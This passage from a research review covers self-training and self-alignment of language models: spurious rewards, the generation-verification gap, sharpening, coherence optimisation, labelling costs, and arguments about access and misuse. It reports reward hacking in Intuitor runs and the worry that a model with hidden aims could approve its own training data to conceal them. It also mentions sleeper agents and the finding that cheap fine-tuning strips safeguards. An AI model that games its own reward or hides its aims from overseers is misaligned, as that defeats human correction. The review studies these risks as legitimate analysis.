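Zhao and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking in their final version, but *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that the problem can return with longer training. In its Intuitor training runs on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty could keep rising while accuracy fell. In one example, self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best point in training to 101.60 at the end, and the answer was still wrong. This happens partly because self-certainty is an average, so many very confident tokens can outweigh a few uncertain ones at the steps that matter.

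### Why random rewards can help

Random labels in a prompt recovered much of ICM's gain, and random rewards can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. With Llama and OLMo 2, random rewards helped little or did harm. The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

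*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that even rewarding wrong majority answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but not Llama. In Zhao and colleagues' test, random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B, so the effect doesn't extend to every Qwen model or prompt format.

Researchers disagree about the cause, and the review lists three explanations:

- **Existing habits.** GRPO limits how much one update can change the model, which is called clipping. Under random rewards, clipping may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B this includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with maths. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that these updates mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and carry little information about which answers are right.
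- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It had probably seen many of the problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains to this memory. It found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo.
- **Model strength.** The effect of clipping may be too small to explain the gains, and some stronger models outside the Qwen family improve too.

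*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the outcome depends partly on the model being trained. It trained two versions of OLMo 2, taken from different points in the model's original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The results differed, which can't be due to chance in which answers were rewarded. Training on random text that gave no hint of a task brought little improvement.

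These findings cast doubt on the largest gains from label-free training, many of which come from Qwen models on older maths benchmarks. The gains for Llama and OLMo models are better evidence, and they are smaller. On MATH-500, majority voting raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 15 points, compared with 37 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Intuitor raised OLMo 2's score by 7 points and Llama 3.2 3B's by 4, while training with the answer key raised them by 7 and 6.

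## Theory of what a model can gain from its own outputs

According to the data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about anything outside it. A model that writes answers, judges them and trains on the result should therefore know no more about the world than it did at the start. The most common explanation for how self-training can still help is that the original model has "hidden knowledge" it can't easily use, and training makes this knowledge easier to get at without adding to it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) builds on this explanation.

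Similarly, a Sudoku's clues determine its solution, so filling in the grid adds no information, but the finished grid is far more useful than the clues. The inequality doesn't account for how much computation is needed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information for learners with limited computing power, and computation can create information under this measure.

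### The gap between writing and judging

A model can improve on its own answers if it recognises good ones more often than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J\big(f[w_g]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $J(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s answers, such as the share that are correct. $f[w_g]$ stands for the same answers after judge $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The gap is the most that training on the filtered answers should add, apart from side effects such as learning the expected answer format. That gain requires answers that vary in quality, a judge that does better than chance, and training that closely reproduces the filtered answers.

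Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time. It writes two answers to each question, and a judge picks one. Both answers are correct in 9% of cases and both are wrong in 49%, so the judge's choice only matters in the other 42%. If the judge is right on 80% of these mixed pairs, the chosen answers are correct in 9 + 0.8 × 42 = 42.6% of cases, a gap of 12.6 points. In general, with accuracy $p$ and a judge that is right on a share $q$ of mixed pairs:

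$$\text{gap} = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

The gap is zero when the judge guesses ($q = 0.5$) and negative when it does worse than that.

The effect of several rounds of training depends on how the judge's errors are spread across questions. The table compares two cases, assuming that each round reproduces the chosen answers exactly. In the first, the judge has an 80% chance of being right on any mixed pair. In the second, it is always right on four-fifths of the questions and always wrong on the rest, for instance because it shares a common misconception.

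| Round | Accuracy, errors at random | Accuracy, errors on the same fifth | Accuracy on that fifth alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 9% |
| 2 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 75.4% | about 0% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 79.7% | about 0% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The two judges look equally good after one round, but with the biased judge, accuracy can't rise above 80%. On the questions that judge misjudges, the model stops giving the correct answers it used to give 30% of the time. This loss is easy to miss because average accuracy keeps rising.

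Real models reach their ceiling quickly. Song and colleagues had base models write 128 answers to each problem and judge them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The smallest models had no gap to begin with under nearly all judging methods, which fits SAO's failure to improve a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With some judging methods, the gap grew steadily with the computation used in the model's original training, after the team adjusted for each model's room to improve.

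The type of task also matters. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that has never learned a fact usually can't check it either. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and filtering its answers raised its accuracy by 17 points. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, although checking a finished Sudoku is much easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training data included examples of people checking maths solutions, but not Sudoku grids.

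### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues study the simplest possible judge, the probability that the model itself gives to an answer:

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

They use *sharpening* to mean training that moves probability towards the answers with the highest self-reward. Other self-rewards, such as a model's written verdicts, fit the same definition, but most of their proofs concern this one.

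A model needs training to give the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40%. Two equally likely continuations follow "A", so each of those complete answers has a probability of 30%. Only one continuation follows "B", so that answer has a probability of 40%. Always choosing the most likely next token produces an answer that starts with "A" and misses the 40% answer. Finding the most likely complete answer can take an impractical amount of computation, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

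One way to sharpen a model is to draw many answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one and train on it. The number of samples this takes depends on the coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 1% for every prompt, the coefficient is 100, and the model needs about 100 attempts to produce it once. Huang and colleagues prove that methods that only sample answers and read their probabilities need, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes do better.

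Reinforcement learning with this self-reward also has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ again sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. If $\beta$ is 1, training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% end up at about 78, 20 and 2%. This improves the model if the first answer is correct, but makes it worse if the second is.

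Sharpening therefore helps only if probable answers tend to be good ones. Huang and colleagues tested this on seven models and six tasks by drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. This often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. One small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, also assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct maths answers than to its wrong ones. These results support the assumption for reasoning tasks, but the theory doesn't explain why it should hold.

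In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to repeated rounds. They prove that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers, and that the effect of such a start shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But more rounds do not help if the starting model's most likely answer is wrong. The reward in each round is the current model's own log-probability, so the ideal update makes that wrong answer more likely and never changes the order of the answers.

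### Coherence as a short description

Sharpening treats each prompt separately. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical paper from January 2026 by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), considers the answers to a whole set of questions together. Its measure of coherence adds up how well a model predicts each answer $a_n$ from the questions and answers before it:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P\big(a_n \mid q_n,\ (q_1, a_1), \dots, (q_{n-1}, a_{n-1})\big)$$

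ICM's mutual predictability is a close relative that predicts each label from all the others, not just the earlier ones.

The paper illustrates coherence with sauces. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest put mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on fries, and each of these four combinations accounts for 17.5% of people. Mustard is more popular on burgers than mayonnaise (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular on fries by the same margin. But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, with $\chi = \log_2 0.3 = -1.74$, compared with $-2.51$ for mustard and ketchup.

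Without the minus sign, these numbers are description lengths. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable combinations, so it needs about 1.74 bits for the first pair of answers and 2.51 bits for the second. Maximising coherence therefore means looking for the set of answers with the shortest description under the pretrained model.

Statisticians have long used description length as a regulariser, a penalty on complicated explanations. A large model can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so a good fit on labelled questions may say little about the others. A short description leaves less room for this kind of accidental fit. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

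$$\big|\text{accuracy on all questions} - \text{accuracy on labelled questions}\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

$N$ is the number of correctly labelled questions, drawn at random. If $N = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the accuracy of a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe can differ by at most about 10 percentage points between the labelled questions and the full set. If the answers take 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 32 points.

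The bound depends on correct labels, which label-free methods lack. Qiu and colleagues reply that the supervision comes from the pretrained model, which has learned from a huge amount of text. They conjecture that optimising coherence under such a model achieves roughly the same as fitting labels with a penalty for complexity, provided the number of unlabelled questions is right. They acknowledge that their argument for this is heuristic.

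Their main theorem shows that the best guarantee comes from measuring description length with the model closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. But this choice only maximises a lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases, so another regulariser could still do better on ordinary tasks. The team ran no direct comparison. The proof also assumes that question order does not matter, which is only approximately true of language models, and nobody has established how large the error is.

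Another weakness is that pretraining text includes popular errors and political opinions. A false set of answers can also be coherent. Qiu and colleagues argue that most such sets conflict with something else the model has learned and so take more information to describe, but they leave open whether this is enough to identify the true answers. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, bootstrapping marked all liberal opinions as correct, which shows that such conflicts aren't always enough.

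The paper's experiments are small. In one, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% by the end. The average peak was 46%, but finding each run's peak requires an answer key. After many rounds, the text sometimes became unnatural, and the team had to mix in answers based on the original examples to keep the process stable.

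In another experiment, a model with 0.6 billion parameters examined GPT-5's solutions to hard maths problems, including some that GPT-5 had been asked to make deceptive. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities than the honest ones when it read each solution separately, but the honest ones scored higher when it measured how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. This suggests that checking answers for coherence can reveal problems that a weak judge misses in a single answer. However, deception on request may be easier to detect than deception a model learns in training.

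### When self-training amplifies errors

Critics of training on model feedback argue that it can amplify the faults of the starting model. A model that doesn't recognise one of its bad habits will approve answers that show the habit and then learn from them. Researchers who train models on cheap, imperfect labels have known of this risk for decades. The worst case is a model that has hidden aims and understands that it is in training. As its own judge, it could approve answers that serve those aims and conceal the evidence. The critics would rather have models point out flaws and people make the final decision. That is slower and sometimes less accurate, but it limits how much influence a model has over its own training data.

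Theory supports the objection when the judge's errors are systematic. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse a model that repeatedly generates data, keeps what a judge accepts and retrains on it. They work with linear regression, in which the model estimates a set of numbers $\theta^*$. The judge accepts data close to its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and its bias is the distance between the two:

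$$\Delta = \lVert \theta^* - \theta_c \rVert$$

Filtering removes random noise, so accuracy can improve at first. Over many rounds, however, the model moves to the judge's estimate instead of the true value, and a stricter judge changes only how fast it gets there. If the model started closer to the truth than the judge, it gets worse. SAO's judge swap is consistent with this, since the same model ended up with quite different win rates depending on which judge's verdicts it learned from.

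Having no judge at all can be worse. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own output 40 times. The digits became sharper with a filter and degenerated without one. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that a model trained on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times the generator's original training set, was still worse than the generator. The new model overtook the generator only when the filter's quality exceeded about 0.6, where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is perfect.

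Both papers use judges from outside the model, so their results are optimistic for self-judging. A model's errors as a judge probably overlap with its errors as a writer, because both come from the same training. Kolář's frozen copy, for example, detected nothing wrong with a sleeper agent until the trigger appeared. The faults most likely to grow are those that the model consistently mistakes for good behaviour. Random errors tend to cancel out, and a model can correct faults it recognises, as in Constitutional AI's revisions.

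### More reliable, or more capable?

If these accounts are right, self-training should mainly make a model use its existing abilities more reliably, which can matter a great deal in practice. If the steps of a ten-step task are independent, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time finishes the task in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes in about 60%. But the theory gives little reason to expect self-training to add new factual knowledge, or skills whose parts are missing from the starting model.

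The best-known test of this prediction uses reinforcement learning with answer keys or code tests, which give the model more outside information than self-alignment does. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem that a model solves 2% of the time adds little to pass@1, but the model has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

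Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with more attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Base models could solve almost all the problems that their trained versions could, and they gave the trained models' solutions a high probability. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest problems, and found at least one valid solution for most of those the base models had solved.

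They conclude that this training helps models find solutions more efficiently but doesn't expand the range of problems they can solve, whereas distillation from a stronger model does. They tested open models with fairly short training and did not settle whether much more training would change the result.

Later papers dispute both the measure and the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that a falling total can hide real gains: some problems became solvable during training, while others were lost because the model had trained too long on problems it could already solve. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) also reconciles the two views. It suggests that training first concentrates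 on familiar solutions, which narrows the range, and may later strengthen unlikely but better ones.

Other researchers ask whether a model can combine simple skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers and with structures that weren't in their training. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations only if the model had already mastered the separate skills. Otherwise, it only made existing solutions more frequent.

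*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a stricter condition. Its models had the separate skills but learned to solve problems of three to five parts only if they had already seen some two-part examples. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that shifting probability between existing solutions can't explain all the gains, and that the outcome depends on which component skills the base model has.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could produce almost any solution. Yue and colleagues count a solution as already present in the base model if the model finds it within a realistic number of attempts, up to about a thousand. A skill that goes from one success in a million attempts to one in two is new for practical purposes, even if training only shifted probability. The survey *Reward Modeling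 for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that training mostly sharpens what a model already does well but can produce new behaviour near the edge of its abilities. It also warns that models may have seen the test problems before.

The evidence for new abilities applies only partly to self-alignment, which has no answer key to reward a correct solution the first time it appears. A majority vote gives no reward to a correct answer that appears once in 64 attempts, and a reward based on the model's own probabilities favours more common wrong answers. A model judging its own outputs could pick out the rare solution, but only on tasks where it can recognise a correct answer that it almost never writes.

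## The case that self-alignment widens access

Some papers on self-alignment claim that it will let more people build aligned models. Yin and colleagues expect SAO to make language technology more accessible to "individuals and organizations with limited resources". Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, write that their method could "democratize the development of aligned AI systems". Both papers make the claim in a closing statement and don't argue for it. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

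1. Human labels and proprietary judges are expensive or hard to get.
2. Self-alignment can replace them.
3. So more developers can align models.
4. It is good if more developers can do so.

### What a judgment costs

Published prices for one human comparison of two answers range from under a dollar to more than ten. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67, excluding the cost of training annotators, based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports paying ¥6.3, a little under a dollar, for three people to label each pair. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses $1.30. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised 2026) gives a range from about $1 to over $10.

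A closed model is far cheaper than human labelers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates that each of its judgments costs $0.06, including a repeat with the answers in reverse order, and Lambert now puts the cost below one cent. So the first premise holds for the price of human labels, but proprietary judges are a problem mainly because of their providers' terms.

Human labels are also hard to buy. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with data delivered weekly over six weeks, as small. Vendors have limited capacity and favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait. Their default terms often forbid buyers from releasing the results openly. Buyers will probably also throw away much of the early data while they and the vendor work out what they want.

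Public datasets avoid the contract, but they usually compare answers from other models. Preference labels work best when they compare answers from the model being trained or a close relative. A self-aligned model always trains on its own answers, which is an advantage for a small team.

### What a small laboratory would spend

Yin and colleagues trained Gemma on four A100 GPUs but give no running time or price. A rough estimate needs these assumptions:

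- The model has 9 billion parameters and trains once on 60,000 pairs. A prompt has 200 tokens and an answer 800, so training covers 120 million tokens.
- Training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and reading a text takes two. Both are common rules of thumb.
- An A100 runs at 30% of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second.
- When it handles many prompts at once, it generates 2,000 tokens a second.
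- Renting an A100 costs $2 an hour.

Training then takes

$$\frac{6 \times (9 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.2 \times 10^{8})}{0.3 \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 3600} \approx 19 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

Generating the prompts and answers takes another 15 GPU-hours, and judging the pairs takes about 6. The total is roughly 40 GPU-hours, or ten hours on four GPUs, which costs about $80. A team that needs ten attempts to find good settings would spend about $800.

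Yu and colleagues publish a running time, which allows a loose check on the estimate for SAO. One reinforcement learning run on an 8-billion-parameter model took about 16 hours on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs, or about 128 GPU-hours. The method and the chip are different, but even if the SAO estimate is several times too low, a run costs hundreds of dollars rather than tens of thousands.

The laboratory pays for generating answers and for training whoever judges them, so the table compares only the cost of the judgments.

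| Judge | Price per pair | 10,000 pairs | 60,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | $0.67 | $6,700 | $40,200 |
| People (*Human or Synthetic?*) | $1.30 | $13,000 | $78,000 |
| People (Lambert) | $1 to $10 | $10,000 to $100,000 | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| Closed model (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | $0.06 | $600 | $3,600 |
| Closed model (Lambert) | under $0.01 | under $100 | under $600 |
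| The model itself (estimate above) | about $0.0002 | $2 | $13 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from replacing human labelers with any model. Using the model being trained as the judge, instead of a closed model, saves at most a few thousand dollars more, which is less than an engineer's monthly salary in many countries. Self-judging matters more to a developer who can't accept the provider's terms or can't send sensitive data to an outside company.

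SAO is also cheap because Google had already paid to turn Gemma into an assistant. ALMA, which was designed to need fewer human labels, starts from a base model and uses 512 H100 GPUs for five days, or about 61,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, which is low for that chip, this would cost about $123,000, compared with $78,000 for 60,000 human judgments at $1.30 each.

### Whether the model's own verdicts are good enough

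According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, academic studies find that AI-written preference data performs about as well as human data, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The companies may know of benefits that published benchmarks don't measure, or they may just be protecting an investment.

*Human or Synthetic?* compares human and synthetic data at equal cost. Synthetic data gave better results on small budgets. As spending grew, human data caught up on helpfulness but not on summarisation, and this held for every assumed price between $1.00 and $1.60 per human label. The result supports the argument that self-alignment widens access, since that argument concerns developers with small budgets.

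The accuracy of AI labels also depends on the type of task. Human evaluators in *HRLAIF* found the labels much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Lambert describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and AI preferences as the reverse. Bias is worse than noise for a model that learns from its own judgments, because it doesn't average out.

Most of this evidence is about judgments made by a separate and often stronger model. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, says that synthetic data opened the field to people who couldn't afford human data, but that it only worked in post-training once GPT-4-class models existed. If a small laboratory uses its own 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, that model may be below that level.

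*Think-with-Rubrics* shows how easily self-alignment can come to rely on outside models and labels. Before answering, the model writes a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer must do, and during training it is rewarded for meeting its own checklist. This worked slightly better than a reward based on the dataset's reference checklists, averaging 57.2% against 56.8% on three tests of following instructions. But the base model, Qwen3-8B, started at 46.2%, and imitating 5,000 answers from Google's closed Gemini-2.5-Flash had raised its score to 53.2% before it trained on its own checklists. That first step accounts for almost two-thirds of the total improvement. A separate model, trained with the help of a larger one and existing preference labels, decided whether each answer met the checklist.

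### Running the technique and choosing the values

Even if self-alignment becomes cheap enough for a university or a city council, the people the resulting model affects may still have no say in how it behaves. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish the technical problem of making a system follow given rules from the normative problem of deciding which rules it should follow, which writers on alignment often conflate. They class human-feedback training and Constitutional AI as answers to the technical problem, because either experts or the public could supply the labels or principles. Self-alignment belongs in the same class, since it leaves open who picks the values.

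Steingrüber and Baum then ask why the public, rather than experts in ethics, should choose the rules. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer. So a developer can't defend a model's rules just by showing that they are correct, and a fair public procedure might supply the missing justification.

One argument for such a procedure is that it gives better results. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters rarely meet these conditions and that experts could vote too. A self-judging model fits the conditions even less well, because the same training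 shapes every verdict, so asking it 101 times doesn't produce 101 independent votes.

Their main interest is in a different argument, that imposing rules on people without their consent is wrong even when the results are good. They give the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. For this to justify public choice over expert choice, four claims have to hold:

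1. A developer can coerce people through a model's rules.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Leaving the rules to experts couldn't prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with each. A democratic procedure has its own rules, such as equal votes, which also need a justification. People who disagree deeply may agree on too little to guide a model. Experts might justify their choice another way, such as by weighting several moral theories by their plausibility.

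The first claim bears most on access. An assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce users who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't coerce its customers. The refusal becomes coercive if that assistant is the only practical way to shop. Steingrüber and Baum therefore see a supply of differently aligned systems as a safeguard, whether experts or the public write the rules. This is the best support for the fourth premise, because cheaper alignment makes such a supply more likely. But the systems must differ in their values. A hundred assistants that all inherit Gemma's preferences would add little choice. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, with institutions that prevent monopolies and overly uniform alignment.

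### Matching a model to different populations

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (June 2026), Mahbub, Pei and Feng tested whether a model can work out a group's values without labels from its members. The study covers 13 countries, three US political affiliations and four preferred conversation styles.

For each group, the team gave the base version of Llama 3.1 70B a set of claims such as "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'". ICM searched for the True and False labels that fit together best. The team then put the labelled claims into the prompt of the instruction-tuned version and tested it on new questions. Because the method doesn't train the model, it shows what information the model has about a group, but not whether training would make it reflect that group reliably.

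On national opinions, accuracy rose from 63.9% without examples to 71.7% with examples labeled by ICM, compared with 71.2% when the labels came from the survey itself. On the opinions of US political groups, it rose from 69.5% to 81.9% with ICM's labels, compared with 81.0% with the survey's. In a third test, the model wrote free text on political questions, and another model scored how well the text represented each group, out of five. The score for Republicans rose from 2.80 to 3.88 while the score for Democrats barely moved from 4.75, so the examples closed about half of the gap between the two groups.

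To see whether coherence mattered, the team also tested labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less consistent with one another. These did worse in all four tests. For national opinions, the paper's text reports a gap of about eight points, but the detailed results show 67.0% against 71.7%, a gap of 4.7 points.

Although the averages don't show it, results improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues then added four human labels for each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy. They chose the questions on which ICM was least confident, fixed their labels to the correct answers, and ran the search again. The table gives accuracy on new questions, including results for two other ways of choosing the four questions.

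| Questions chosen by | Nigeria | Indonesia | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICM's lowest confidence | 70% | 61% | 76% |
| The prompted model's lowest confidence | 37% | 54% | 72% |
| Chance | 42% | 54% | 61% |

The Nigerian result is the most striking, but its size is unclear. The paper reports a 33% gain in one place and "more than thirty points from a roughly even baseline" in another. Thirty points above an even baseline would be about 80%, not 70%. A relative gain of 33%, from roughly 53% to 70%, fits the other figures better.

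There are other reasons for caution. The comparison used a single random seed. With the other two ways of choosing questions, four correct labels left Nigeria below an even baseline, which suggests a lot of noise. The paper calls these runs simulations, and the "human" labels appear to be answers already recorded in the survey. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the low scores to a lack of text from these populations, but Britain has plenty of text in English. In the other ten countries, the extra labels made no significant difference.

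If the Nigerian result holds up, it supports a more modest version of the access argument. A developer serving a group that the model represents poorly would still need people from that group, but perhaps only a few, to answer well-chosen questions. Even then, the model learns the majority answer in a country of more than 200 million people, which leaves out Nigerians who disagree. No one has asked any Nigerian whether the model should answer on their behalf.

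The evidence is weakest for some of the developers who might need self-alignment most. SAO, *Think-with-Rubrics* and the pluralism study all report results on tests in English. Methods that draw out what a model already knows should work less well in a language with little text online, but these experiments don't measure how much less. They also don't include a model built by a public body. The closest case is OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Its 32-billion-parameter version did well with ICM's labels, and on US political opinions it did better with them than with the survey's own labels. The 7-billion-parameter version got worse in three of the four tests.

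### Objections and replies

Critics can argue that a self-aligned model mostly reproduces its maker's values. In SAO, for example, Google had already trained Gemma to prefer certain responses. When Yin and colleagues removed each of the four judging criteria in turn, the plain win rate fell by less than 1.5 points every time. The criteria overlap, so this result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that Gemma's existing preferences matter more than the developer's instructions.

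A supporter can reply that developers can start from a base model and write their own principles, as Sun and colleagues did. Mahbub and colleagues ran their search on base models partly because earlier research had found that these reflect the values of different countries better than finished assistants do. This only partly answers the objection, because the company that trained the base model chose its training text, and very few organisations can afford to train another.

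Weak models are also poor judges, which may be why SAO failed to improve a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The method may fail for the people with the least computing power. In the pluralism study, only the largest model fully matched the survey labels on national opinions, while the others recovered roughly half to two-thirds of the possible gain. However, SAO clearly improved a Gemma model with only 2 billion parameters, and when the task was to predict which style of answer a user would prefer, the smaller model in each family gained more from ICM than the larger one. A developer can also use a larger open-weight model as the judge, which avoids relying on closed providers but means adopting another company's preferences.

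The hardest objection to answer is that the main evidence for SAO, a higher win rate, does not show that the model behaves more safely. A developer can add safety to the principles, as in Constitutional AI and SGASA, but someone still has to test whether the finished model refuses what it should when users try to get around its rules. Self-alignment produces training data, so it does not lower the cost of that testing, and a small laboratory that saves $78,000 on labels may have no one on staff who knows how to do it.

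## The case that self-alignment makes misuse easier

A method that lets a small laboratory train a model on principles it chooses also lets a fraudster or a secret police force do so. Developers of these methods often admit this, usually in a paragraph near the end of a paper, but they don't estimate how much it matters. That depends on what someone with bad aims could already do without self-alignment.

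### What the developers concede

*Constitutional AI* acknowledges the risk of misuse most fully. Bai and colleagues write that their ideas "have a dual use", like most methods for controlling what a model does. They say that each step from prompting to human feedback to written principles makes it easier to train a model that behaves as its creators intend, and therefore easier to train a harmful one.

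*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also warns about accidents. A developer who needs less human feedback can release a model that few people have tested or observed, and it may fail in ways nobody foresaw. The paper also describes a benefit for workers, since fewer people have to provoke models into writing offensive text. Its stated goal is to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it entirely.

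Anthropic repeated the warning in an April 2023 policy summary of the work by Bai and colleagues, and added that the method is no substitute for robust testing before release. The summary also lists lower cost as an advantage because it encourages developers to adopt the method, but lower cost encourages developers with bad aims just as much.

*Think-with-Rubrics* claims wider access and concedes a misuse risk in the same statement. Yu and colleagues write that a model which follows instructions more closely could produce content that "more precisely satisfies undesirable requirements". They add that other alignment work shares this risk. That is true of the kind of risk, but the amount could still differ. If a cheaper method brings in developers who couldn't afford the older ones, some of them will have bad aims, and the method will have given them help that the older ones did not. Yin and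 colleagues also claim wider access for SAO but don't mention misuse.

These statements run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Self-alignment makes a model more capable, including at harmful tasks.
- It makes a model more obedient to whatever aims the trainer sets.
- It leaves fewer people who see the training data and might object.

Self-alignment makes misuse easier only if it offers something that existing options don't. Someone who wants a harmful model can already train on public human labels, distil a stronger model, or download an open model that someone else has altered. The last option is realistic because, as *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out, a little further training can cheaply override a model's safeguards.

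### More capability

Yin and colleagues tested the same assistants before and after self-training with SAO, along with versions trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with existing labels. The table below shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

| | Gemma-2-9B-it | With SAO | With UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With SAO | With UltraFeedback |
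| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.34 | 80.29 | 81.96 | 75.66 | 76.72 | 55.65 |
| Math500 (harder maths) | 46.40 | 49.60 | 47.60 | – | – | – |
| MMLU | 72.30 | 72.02 | 71.82 | 65.72 | 65.72 | 66.51 |
| ARC (science questions) | 71.08 | 71.50 | 69.11 | 61.95 | 63.57 | 66.64 |
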